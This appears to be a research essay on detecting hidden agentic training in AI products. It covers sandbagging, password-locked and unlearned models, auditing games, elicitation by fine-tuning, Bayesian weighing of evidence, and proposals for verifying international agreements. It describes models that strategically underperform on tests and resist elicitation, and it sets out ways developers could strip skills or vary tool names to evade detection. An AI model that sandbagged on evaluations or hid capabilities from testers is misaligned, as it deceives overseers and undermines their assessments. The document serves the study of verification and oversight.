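A product can also do worse on tests than in normal use. A developer might train it to do this, or the model might do it without the developer's knowledge, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. If the model does it without the developer's knowledge, the developer may sincerely believe that its product is a poor agent.

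Checking whether a developer has held capabilities back usually requires more access than a customer has. When METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5, it reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance and had OpenAI answer a checklist of assurances. An outside tester may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and a company that is breaking a rule could lie on the checklist.

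The tester can still compare results on well-known benchmarks with results on tasks that look like ordinary customer work. A product that does clearly better on the ordinary work may be underperforming when it recognises a test. However, contamination raises benchmark scores, so a contaminated product that underperforms on tests could still score about the same on both.

### How much a weak result can tell us

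A strong result is better evidence than a weak one. A product that completes the forty-step repair has shown it has the skill, though not where the skill came from. When a product fails the repair, its company may have trained no agents, trained a bad one, or trained a good one and not released it.

Suppose that a share s of the companies that break a rule against agentic training release only a stripped product, one that shows no sign of the training. If a test detects a share d of the other violators, the share of all violators that it catches is

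d(1 − s)

If half of violators release only a stripped product, even a perfect test catches only the other half. Running more tasks can raise d, the test's detection rate for products that haven't been stripped, but it can't raise the share of violators caught above 1 − s, where s is the share that release only a stripped product.

The next table applies this to 100 companies that say they trained no agents, though 20 of them did. It assumes the test never flags an honest company. The capability-gap alarm would detect the gain from Qin and colleagues' first trajectories about half the time, which makes it comparable to the test that detects half of visible violators.

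| Violators with a stripped product | Caught by a perfect test | Violators among companies that pass | Caught by a test that detects half | Violators among companies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 0% | 10 of 20 | 11% |
| Half | 10 of 20 | 11% | 5 of 20 | 16% |
| Nine in ten | 2 of 20 | 18% | 1 of 20 | 19% |

Before any testing, each company has a 20% chance of being a violator. If half of the violators have stripped their products, passing the more realistic test lowers that chance only to 16%. Nobody knows what share of violators, s, would strip their products in practice, because no such rule is in force.

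### The pressure to sell

Today s is probably low, because companies that pay to train agents want to earn money from them. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public at less than half Mythos Preview's price. It said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too much. OpenAI faced competition in image generation, where Google had already released a similar feature in Gemini (Willison, 2025, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*).

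If a company has strong rivals and no legal reason to hide an agent, several years of weak products are fairly good evidence that it doesn't have a strong agent. A few months are much less informative, since OpenAI took ten months to release a feature it had already announced.

A ban would change the incentives, because selling an agent would expose the company to punishment. In a simple model, a company that has already trained an agent gains by selling it openly only if

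R > qF

where R is the extra profit, q is the chance that a product test catches the company, and F is the penalty. If the extra profit is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 50%, any penalty above $200 million makes open sale a bad bet. A better test raises q and so persuades more violators to strip their products. It may then catch fewer violators than a worse test would, although it does keep their agents off the market.

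The company could still use its agent internally, for example to write the software it sells. The projects METR described would be valuable even if no customer used the agents that completed them, so a penalty only for selling agents would not remove that benefit.

A ban could also make selling more tempting. If rivals obeyed it, customers might pay a lot for a "tool" that could do slightly more than the others, and a violator might put some of its agent's skill into the product. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the business. A large developer with thousands of engineers can profit from an agent it never sells. The question-answering company would find that harder if it is small and earns its money from one product, so a weak product from it would be somewhat better evidence that it had trained no agent.

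## Recovering restricted capabilities from outside

If a company has removed an agentic skill from its product, a tester may be able to recover some of it. How much depends on the tester's access to the model. Anyone with an account can change the prompt, such as by adding worked examples. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples. The company keeps the weights and decides which settings customers can change. If the company has published the weights, the tester can train the model in any way and study or alter its internal activity.

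Much of the evidence on which recovery methods work comes from models in which researchers deliberately hid a skill, so they knew how much there was to recover.

### Models with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a particular sentence, the password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. In the programming experiment, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to restore the skill by training the locked models without the password, and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password.

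Restoring the hidden performance took very little training. In programming and mathematics, where each answer is a long text, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one group of subjects usually restored skill in the others too, even when each group had its own password.

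The method did worse when the demonstrations were poor because they came from a weaker model. The locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own best, however many examples they were trained on. Reinforcement learning worked well in programming but badly in mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution that could be rewarded. It would have the same problem with a product that never completes a forty-step repair.

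In a small model that learned to apply simple functions in sequence, a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as one added later. None of the tasks required an agent, and Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks hard to remove.

Later work compared fine-tuning with other methods. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which again used password-locked models, reports that fine-tuning worked best, that putting examples in the prompt or starting the model's answer for it worked moderately well, and that steering the model's internal activity didn't work. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) partly overturned that last result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They changed the internal activity in a different way and recovered between 94% and 101%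 of the hidden performance in eleven locked models without retraining. Their method needs open weights, and it failed on a model with a more deeply built defence.

### An auditing game

Unlike those researchers, an outside tester doesn't know whether a model is hiding something, and has to avoid accusing honest companies as well as catch dishonest ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two partners tested this in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025).

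One team prepared five models. One of them, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless it received a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on security puzzles that it had to solve as an agent, by running commands. Its password was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions from four spaces to two. The other three had no hidden capabilities. Two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

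The auditors, who were not allowed to train the models, spent 160 working hours on them and judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. They suspected the padded model partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Anyone who tests a product against a predicted score could make the same mistake.

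After another 80 hours, now with permission to fine-tune, the auditors raised their score to two out of five. They exposed Cedar by training on a single demonstration of each task. They ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's agent task, and they wrongly became less suspicious of Oak.

When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's success on the agent task by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from the demonstration can't have come from the skill hidden by the lock. Models without a lock sometimes gained about ten points on other tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the demonstrated moves. Restoring full performance was therefore easier than showing that somebody had hidden it.

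The demonstrations also had to match the task. Training on other tasks improved Cedar almost everywhere but barely improved Oak's agent work. Someone looking for a hidden repair agent should therefore use demonstrations of repairs.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. More recent test models are harder to unlock. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues built models that fail to report software flaws when a weaker overseer would probably miss them too. These models largely withstood prompting and fine-tuning on unrelated text, but only partly withstood training on the task itself. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to resist reward-based attempts to restore chosen skills while performing normally on other tasks.

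As of late 2026, fine-tuning on good examples of the task is still the most dependable way to restore a hidden skill. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, or its developer may have trained it to resist fine-tuning.

### Skills that a developer tried to remove

A company could also try to delete the skill through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Most unlearning experiments concern facts, such as hazardous biology, so they are only indirect evidence about a skill like repairing software over many steps.

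Prompting alone has had mixed results in recovering removed knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) studied two unlearning methods and found that putting five examples in the prompt, or simply rewording the question, could raise accuracy on the removed material more than tenfold. But in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's score on the removed material fell from 78.90 to zero after unlearning, and prompting raised it only to 0.03, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.21. A tester with an ordinary account, limited to prompting, could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

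Light fine-tuning usually reverses unlearning, though findings differ on which examples work. Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the earlier performance by fine-tuning on unrelated data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few relevant examples restored full performance and that irrelevant ones failed. The studies used different unlearning methods, which may explain the conflicting results, but relevant examples are the safer choice.

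Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models treated with two common methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points after modest retraining. Some other models appeared resistant mostly because unlearning had badly damaged their general ability. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that outperformed its rivals at forgetting, but its results also got worse after retraining. It is therefore hard for a company to keep a finished model good enough to sell while deleting a skill so thoroughly that a tester with the weights can't restore it.

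A fine-tuning service gives the company more protection. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) found that retraining restored very little when each adjustment to the model was small, and suggests that companies could limit the size of the adjustments customers can make. The company can also see the customer's examples and refuse them. A failed attempt to restore a capability through such a service may therefore reflect only the service's limits.

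### Did the tester find the skill or teach it?

Suppose the question-answering company offers fine-tuning. A tester trains the product on a few hundred repair trajectories, and it becomes a good agent. The company can reply that the tester taught it to be one, since fine-tuning on trajectories is agentic training. This reply is plausible because small fine-tunes can add a lot of capability to some models.

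Outsiders who train a released product further can't tell from the training method alone whether they have recovered a capability or created one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that both imitation and reinforcement learning can bring out behaviour that was already within the model's reach or add behaviour that wasn't. The final score isn't enough either, because with enough examples, a product that never had the capability could reach the same level as one that had it removed.

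The amount of training is more informative. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓᵢ − L over the training examples, where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Both losses can be measured in bits. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 1 over the first 10 examples and then stays there, the EDL is about 10 bits. If the same fall takes 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 1,000 bits. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and found that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

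Donoway and colleagues point out that a model learns the required answer format quickly, so its results can jump early even if it has no hidden skill. The tester of the question-answering product should therefore count completed repairs rather than correctly written commands, and could first train the product briefly on the command format alone.

### The comparison model

Nobody knows in advance how many fine-tuning examples a product without hidden training would need. The tester can estimate this by giving the same fine-tuning to a comparison model with known training and similar general ability. If the product needs far fewer examples than the comparison model, it probably started with more of the skill.

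Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a nearly ideal version of this test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster, so the speed of learning distinguished the models where outputs alone would not have. They found the same with arithmetic, where one model had once learned multiplication and division and the other hadn't.

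The next table shows hypothetical test results for the question-answering product. Each score is the share of 200 new repair tasks that the model completes.

| Repair trajectories used in fine-tuning | Product (%) | Comparison model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 31 | 8 |
| 30 | 44 | 14 |
| 100 | 51 | 24 |
| 300 | 54 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 48 |
| 3,000 | 56 | 54 |

The two models look alike before fine-tuning and after 3,000 trajectories, but differ greatly in between. If the tester chose 40% as the target beforehand, interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale gives estimates of about 21 trajectories for the product to reach it and about 420 for the comparison model, so the product learned about 20 times faster.

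That ratio is imprecise. With 200 tasks, each score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 50. Real learning curves can also dip. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Kimi-Dev, the software-repair model, on growing sets of trajectories, one version did significantly worse at 200 trajectories than the rest of its curve suggested. They thought it might have memorised a narrow set of examples. The tester should therefore repeat the fine-tuning with different samples of trajectories.

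The choice of comparison model matters even more. If its developer also trained it on agent data, declared or not, both models will learn quickly and the ratio will be close to one. Few strong models from 2026 are known to be free of such data. With an older comparison model, the product might learn faster just because it is a better model overall.

### Why a fast learner may be innocent

Ordinary pretraining gives models many skills that take little further training to bring out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between pretrained models and fully fine-tuned ones, although no one had deliberately hidden capabilities in those models. A strong base model trained on many bug reports or agent logs from the web might likewise need only a few demonstrations to start acting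 as an agent.

Kimi-Dev shows how large an innocent advantage might be. It needed only 100 trajectories to match the best score its base model reached with 5,016. Measured in tokens, the difference is 48-fold, more than twice the ratio in the illustrative case, though some of it may come from the synthetic agent data in Kimi-Dev's midtraining. If the question-answering company's written problems included many real bugs, a ratio of 20 would not be surprising.

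The comparison model should therefore match the product in fixing bugs as well as in general ability. To check whether the product learns everything quickly, the tester can also teach both models an unrelated skill that neither developer is likely to have trained, such as an invented board game. If the product learns the game five times faster, only a factor of four in the repair result is specific to agent work.

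Another check adapts a method from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). The study fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy, though the training examples can't have taught them those answers. A tester could similarly fine-tune the product on demonstrations in which every command works and no test fails. If the product then recovers well from planted errors, it didn't learn recovery from the demonstrations. It might still have learned it from reasoning training, so the tester should run the same test on the comparison model.

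Even a convincing result would show only that the skill, or most of what it requires, was in the product before testing, not who put it there.

### Skills that aren't in the released weights

All these methods depend on some of the restricted capability remaining in the product. A company can avoid them by training a separate model for release. Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They then trained new models to imitate models that had been through unlearning. These were much harder to retrain on the removed material than the models they imitated, and in some cases about as hard as a model that had never seen it.

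Companies already train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, so a company might release a model that lacks its agent's skill without meaning to hide anything. A company could also remove the skill on purpose with less computing power than retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues developed a version of this imitation training that partly scrambles the old weights and then repairs them. At its strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. Their main experiments used models with about 100 million parameters, so the saving could be different for a commercial product.

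If the question-answering company released a model of this kind and kept its agent for internal use, the released model would learn to repair software about as slowly as a comparison model with no hidden agentic training. The tester could still turn it into an agent by training it on enough trajectories, but the skill would come from the tester's trajectories.

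## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do next

A tester may by now have several findings about the question-answering product, none of which settles whether its company trained an agent. Bayes' rule combines these findings into a single probability. An authority can use that probability to decide whether to test further, question the company, ask for its records or send inspectors.

### From findings to a probability

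The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of hidden agentic training before anyone considers the findings. Suppose that 5 in every 100 companies that say they trained no agents did in fact train one. The prior is then 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the company trained agents than if it didn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

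new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of a to b equal a probability of a/(a + b). A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

The ratios in the next table are illustrative, and so are the probabilities and costs in the examples after it. Nobody has measured such ratios on a large set of models with known training.

| Finding | Illustrative ratio | Why it isn't larger |
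|---|---|---|
| Reliable tool calls | 1.2 | Ordinary instruction data teaches them too |
| Good recovery from errors | 3 | Reasoning training may also improve recovery |
| Unexplained capability gap | 4 | Predictions of agent scores are often far off |
| Interface trace | 5 | The trace may come from web data or another company's agent |

If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply to 72. The odds become 72 to 19, which is a probability of about 79%.

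But recovery and the capability gap are probably not independent, because good recovery also raises scores on long tasks. In a hypothetical set of 100 products with hidden agent training and 100 without, 60 of the trained products recover well and 40 show a gap, compared with 20 and 10 of the untrained ones. These counts give the ratios of 3 and 4. If the two findings were independent within each group, 24 trained products and 2 untrained ones would show both, a ratio of 12. If 30 trained products and 6 untrained ones show both instead, the findings together give a ratio of only 5. The overall ratio then falls from 72 to 30, and the probability falls to about 61%.

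If the tester never looked for the interface trace, the ratio is 6 and the probability is about 24%. If the tester looked and found nothing, the probability should be a little lower. For example, if 25% of trained products and 5% of untrained ones show a trace, finding one has a ratio of 5. Finding none has a ratio of 75/95, or 0.79, which lowers the probability to about 20%.

The prior matters as much as any of the findings.

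| Prior | All findings, independent (ratio 72) | With overlap (ratio 30) | With overlap, no trace test (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 23% | 6% |
| 5% | 79% | 61% | 24% |
| 20% | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 86% |

Two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether the company probably hid agentic training, because they started with different priors. A tester can avoid much of that argument by publishing the likelihood ratios and letting whoever has to act choose the prior. The tester should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the product came under suspicion because it acted like an agent, a prior that already includes that suspicion shouldn't be combined with a likelihood ratio for the same behaviour.

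The calculation has so far treated the company as the only possible source of the training. Suppose that 5% of companies secretly trained an agent, another 10% unknowingly built their product on a supplier's model that had agent training, and 85% did neither. If the findings are 30 times as probable in either of the first two cases as in the last, the weights are 150, 300 and 85. The probability that the company itself trained an agent is then only 28%, and the probability that the skill came from a supplier's model is 56%. Identifying the model that the product started from could therefore be more informative than running another hundred repair tasks.

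### Two hundred products

An authority that tests a whole market will get many false alarms. Suppose it tests products from 200 companies, 10 of which are violators, with a test that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of honest companies. It would flag 8 violators and 19 honest companies, so about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

The test is still informative, because an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 30%. Most alarms are false because honest companies outnumber violators 19 to 1. Of the 173 companies that pass the test, only two are violators.

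With a stricter threshold, the authority makes fewer false accusations but misses more violators. If the test flags 2% of honest companies and catches half of the violators, it produces 5 true alarms and about 4 false ones. Most alarms are then correct, but the other five violators go undetected.

The authority could instead test the 27 flagged products again. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 6 violators and 2 honest companies. But a company whose product did well because it had trained on many real bugs would probably do well on a second set of repair tasks too. If half of the 19 honest companies failed again, only about 40% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The authority should therefore gather a different kind of evidence the second time, for example by searching for traces after the first test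 finds a capability gap.

### How the law and the developers change the numbers

Agent training is common and legal in 2026, so the prior depends on what the tester is asking. If nine in ten strong products contain a model trained on agent data, a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability for one of them from 90% to 98%, and the tester learns little. The prior is lower for a company that specifically denies such training, though the denial may cover only post-training or leave out training done by a supplier.

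The ratios also shrink as agent data spreads. Suppose 60% of trained products recover well, and that share stays the same while agent logs on the web raise the share among untrained products from 20% to 40%. The ratio for good recovery then falls from 3 to 1.5.

A ban would change these numbers in several ways. The prior would fall if most companies obeyed. Honest companies would have a reason to filter agent logs out of their data, so fewer honest products would behave like agents and each finding would be stronger evidence. But some violators would strip the skill from their products before release. If a share s of violators release products that behave just like honest ones, a joint ratio R becomes

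s + (1 − s)R

If half of violators strip these signs from their products, the joint ratio falls from 30 to 15.5 and the probability from 61% to 45%. If nine in ten do, the probability falls to 17%. The correction applies once, to the joint ratio, because a stripped product loses all the signs together. Ratios measured on today's models would not reflect this effect.

Developers who know the test can weaken it without giving up the skill. They could vary the names of tools during training so that only 8% of trained products show an interface trace, instead of 25%. If 5% of untrained products still show one, the likelihood ratio for a trace falls from 5 to 1.6, and the probability of hidden training in the earlier case falls from 61% to 34%. Honest companies may also limit products that would otherwise attract suspicion, which reduces false alarms but gives customers a worse tool.

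Keeping the test's details secret slows this down but makes the test harder to trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the same problem for verification in general and suggest that outsiders could vet some technical details while others stay confidential. For a product test, an authority could publish the method and the alarm threshold but keep the tasks private and replace them regularly.

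### What each level of suspicion can justify

A probability doesn't by itself determine what to do, because some responses cost an honest company far more than others. If a step against an honest company costs C and the same step against a violator is worth B, the step is worth taking when

p > C/(B + C)

where p is the probability of a violation. Suppose that exposing a violator is worth $2 million. A letter that costs an honest company $20,000 to answer is worth sending above a probability of about 1%. A request for records that costs it $500,000 needs 20%. An inspection that costs it $3 million in disruption and exposed secrets needs 60%. With the trace, the question-answering company is just above the threshold for an inspection, at 61%. Without the trace, at 24%, it is only above the threshold for a records request.

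Testers can run more tests without anyone's permission, so even a weak suspicion can justify doing so. The tester should choose the test most likely to change the decision. For a product at 24%, that might mean searching for traces or comparing how quickly the product and a known model learn from repair trajectories.

The next step is to question the developer. Baker and colleagues also start with requests for clarification, and they cite the permanent consultative commissions that some arms control agreements set up to deal with ambiguities. A bare denial provides almost no evidence. If every honest company denies the charge and 90% of violators do too, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Specific answers are more useful because the tester can check them. The company could name the model it started from, say whether its declaration covers midtraining, and describe its "written problems"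 and where they came from.

If the answers don't explain the findings, an authority could ask for training records and checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. A tester can measure recovery on each checkpoint to see where it improves. A large jump during a stage that the company called "reasoning" would show which data to examine. Searching that data for records of actions and results could come close to settling the question. Suppose such a search finds agent trajectories 80% of the time when they exist and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which would bring a probability of 61% back down to 24%.

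The company could hand over the records of a different model. MIRI's *Summary* of a report on verification warns that a country could similarly substitute a weaker model in an evaluation. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, suggests secure hardware that could confirm that the evaluated weights match those in training or deployment. Without such hardware, a tester could at least compare the last checkpoint's answers with the product's earlier answers.

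The company could also refuse. Baker and colleagues note that an authority could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the rules could make refusal itself a violation. The second option seems fairer to companies with trade secrets, because the authority wouldn't have to guess why they refused.

Inspectors can find things that a company left out of its records, for example by interviewing staff separately and comparing the computing bills with the declared work. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues propose a focused investigation of the suspicious people, sites or activities, with more intrusive methods only if that fails. In the most extreme cases, they would let the authority demand that a developer turn off its computing clusters during the investigation. Product tests alone could hardly justify such a shutdown, because at a probability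 of 61%, 39 of every 100 such companies would be innocent.

Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, which could deter a country from hiding one serious violation among many ambiguous ones. I would not apply them to product tests, because the authority would fine some honest companies for making a good product.

### What the verification proposals rely on

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements depend mostly on chips, records and people. They concern agreements between countries, though they say many of the methods should also work for domestic rules.

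In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report behind the summary, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tests the right model. Their methods include data centre visits, logs of chip activity, and limits on how much data can pass between groups of chips. They concentrate on pretraining, though they expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training. They also warn that the science of evaluation is too immature to verify many important properties of a model. MIRI repeated the warning in 2026, judging that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

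A later MIRI draft treaty gives inspectors more direct access to training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Before a monitored run, a country would have to report all the training code and data, and inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty could ban agentic training by leaving the relevant methods off that list. Inspectors would then detect agentic training by reading the code and data instead of inferring it from the finished model's skill.

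Under the draft, the coalition's technical body could still request checkpoints during a monitored run and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limits themselves on capabilities, but they see no way to predict a model's capabilities confidently before it is trained, so they use computing power as a substitute.

That substitute works poorly for agentic training, which can use little compute. The fine-tune of GLM-4.5 on 78 records used less than a thousandth of the compute set as the monitoring threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model for one pass over a million trajectories of 40,000 tokens each would take about 7 × 10^21 operations, which would also fall below the threshold if the draft treated it as a separate run. Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once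 model weights have spread widely (*Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative).

Harack and colleagues list several rules that countries might adopt, and the closest to the one this inquiry assumes is a ban on reinforcement learning methods that can create agents able to plan over long periods. They would check compliance mainly through records. A developer would submit a training plan with the code, data and settings, and keep a training transcript. A "proof of training" would then show that this transcript produced the model. Building the infrastructure to check computations in data centres could take a few years of serious effort.

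Harack and colleagues also give capability tests a supporting role. If a rule forbids some kinds of training data, later evaluations can look for abilities that a model could have learned only from that data. General agentic skill doesn't meet that condition, because models can learn part of it from permitted tool and reasoning training. Knowing the private command names in one company's scaffold comes closer to meeting it. They treat any evaluation as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users keep discovering new abilities for months after release.

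Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips. Two use outside devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to take measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering by national agencies. The paper deals with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Much agentic fine-tuning would therefore be too small for the technical layers to detect.

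Baker and colleagues' closest equivalent to product testing is on their list of 15 supplementary methods, which includes uncertain evaluations of models and public signs of forbidden AI use, such as its economic or scientific effects. They call these methods supplementary because they are limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They add that trying to evade a weak method can expose a violator to a stronger one. For example, a country that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with relevant experience, whose staff could report it. Similarly, a company that removes its agent's skill from a product before release needs engineers to train or filter the released version, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

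### Should a product test trigger an inspection?

The best argument for using product tests this way is that they would make better use of limited inspections. If the authority in the earlier example inspected 27 companies at random, it would expect to find one or two violators, whereas the 27 flagged companies include eight. Even if half of the violators had stripped their products, a flagged company would still be nearly four times as likely as a random one to be a violator.

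The tests also cover small fine-tunes that chip monitoring would miss. Harack and colleagues note that products are among the few parts of AI development that outsiders can see. If a product doesn't fit its declared training, an authority can ask about that specific inconsistency. The tests would also help keep violators' agents off the market.

The case against starts with the 19 honest companies, each of which would have to prove that it did not train an agent. As Harack and colleagues explain, proving that something doesn't exist can take a great deal of evidence. Inspectors might also see trade secrets while checking. Companies that make unusually good tools would attract the most suspicion, which could discourage the products that supporters of tool AI want. A violator with a stripped product could cite the product's good result as evidence of innocence.

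Authorities may also be reluctant to act on an alarm. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one country to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but Baker and colleagues report that nobody has carried one out. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would approve challenge inspections. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need consensus. A benchmark score with a 70% chance of being a false alarm would be a weak basis for asking both countries to agree.

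Under the costs assumed earlier, inspecting all 27 flagged companies would cost the 19 honest ones $57 million, while exposing the eight violators would be worth only $16 million. Asking all 27 for records would cost the honest ones $9.5 million, so it would be worthwhile if the records exposed most of the violators. With these numbers, an alarm from a product test justifies asking for records, but an inspection should wait until the records or another kind of evidence raise the probability of a violation further.

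If an authority already examined every company's training records, product tests would add less, though they could still reveal a product that doesn't match its records. If it had no right to see records, it would have to either do nothing or inspect on weaker evidence, which would mean inspecting many more honest companies. In either case, it should inspect some randomly chosen companies that passed the product tests, so that a violator can't avoid inspection just by releasing a weak product.
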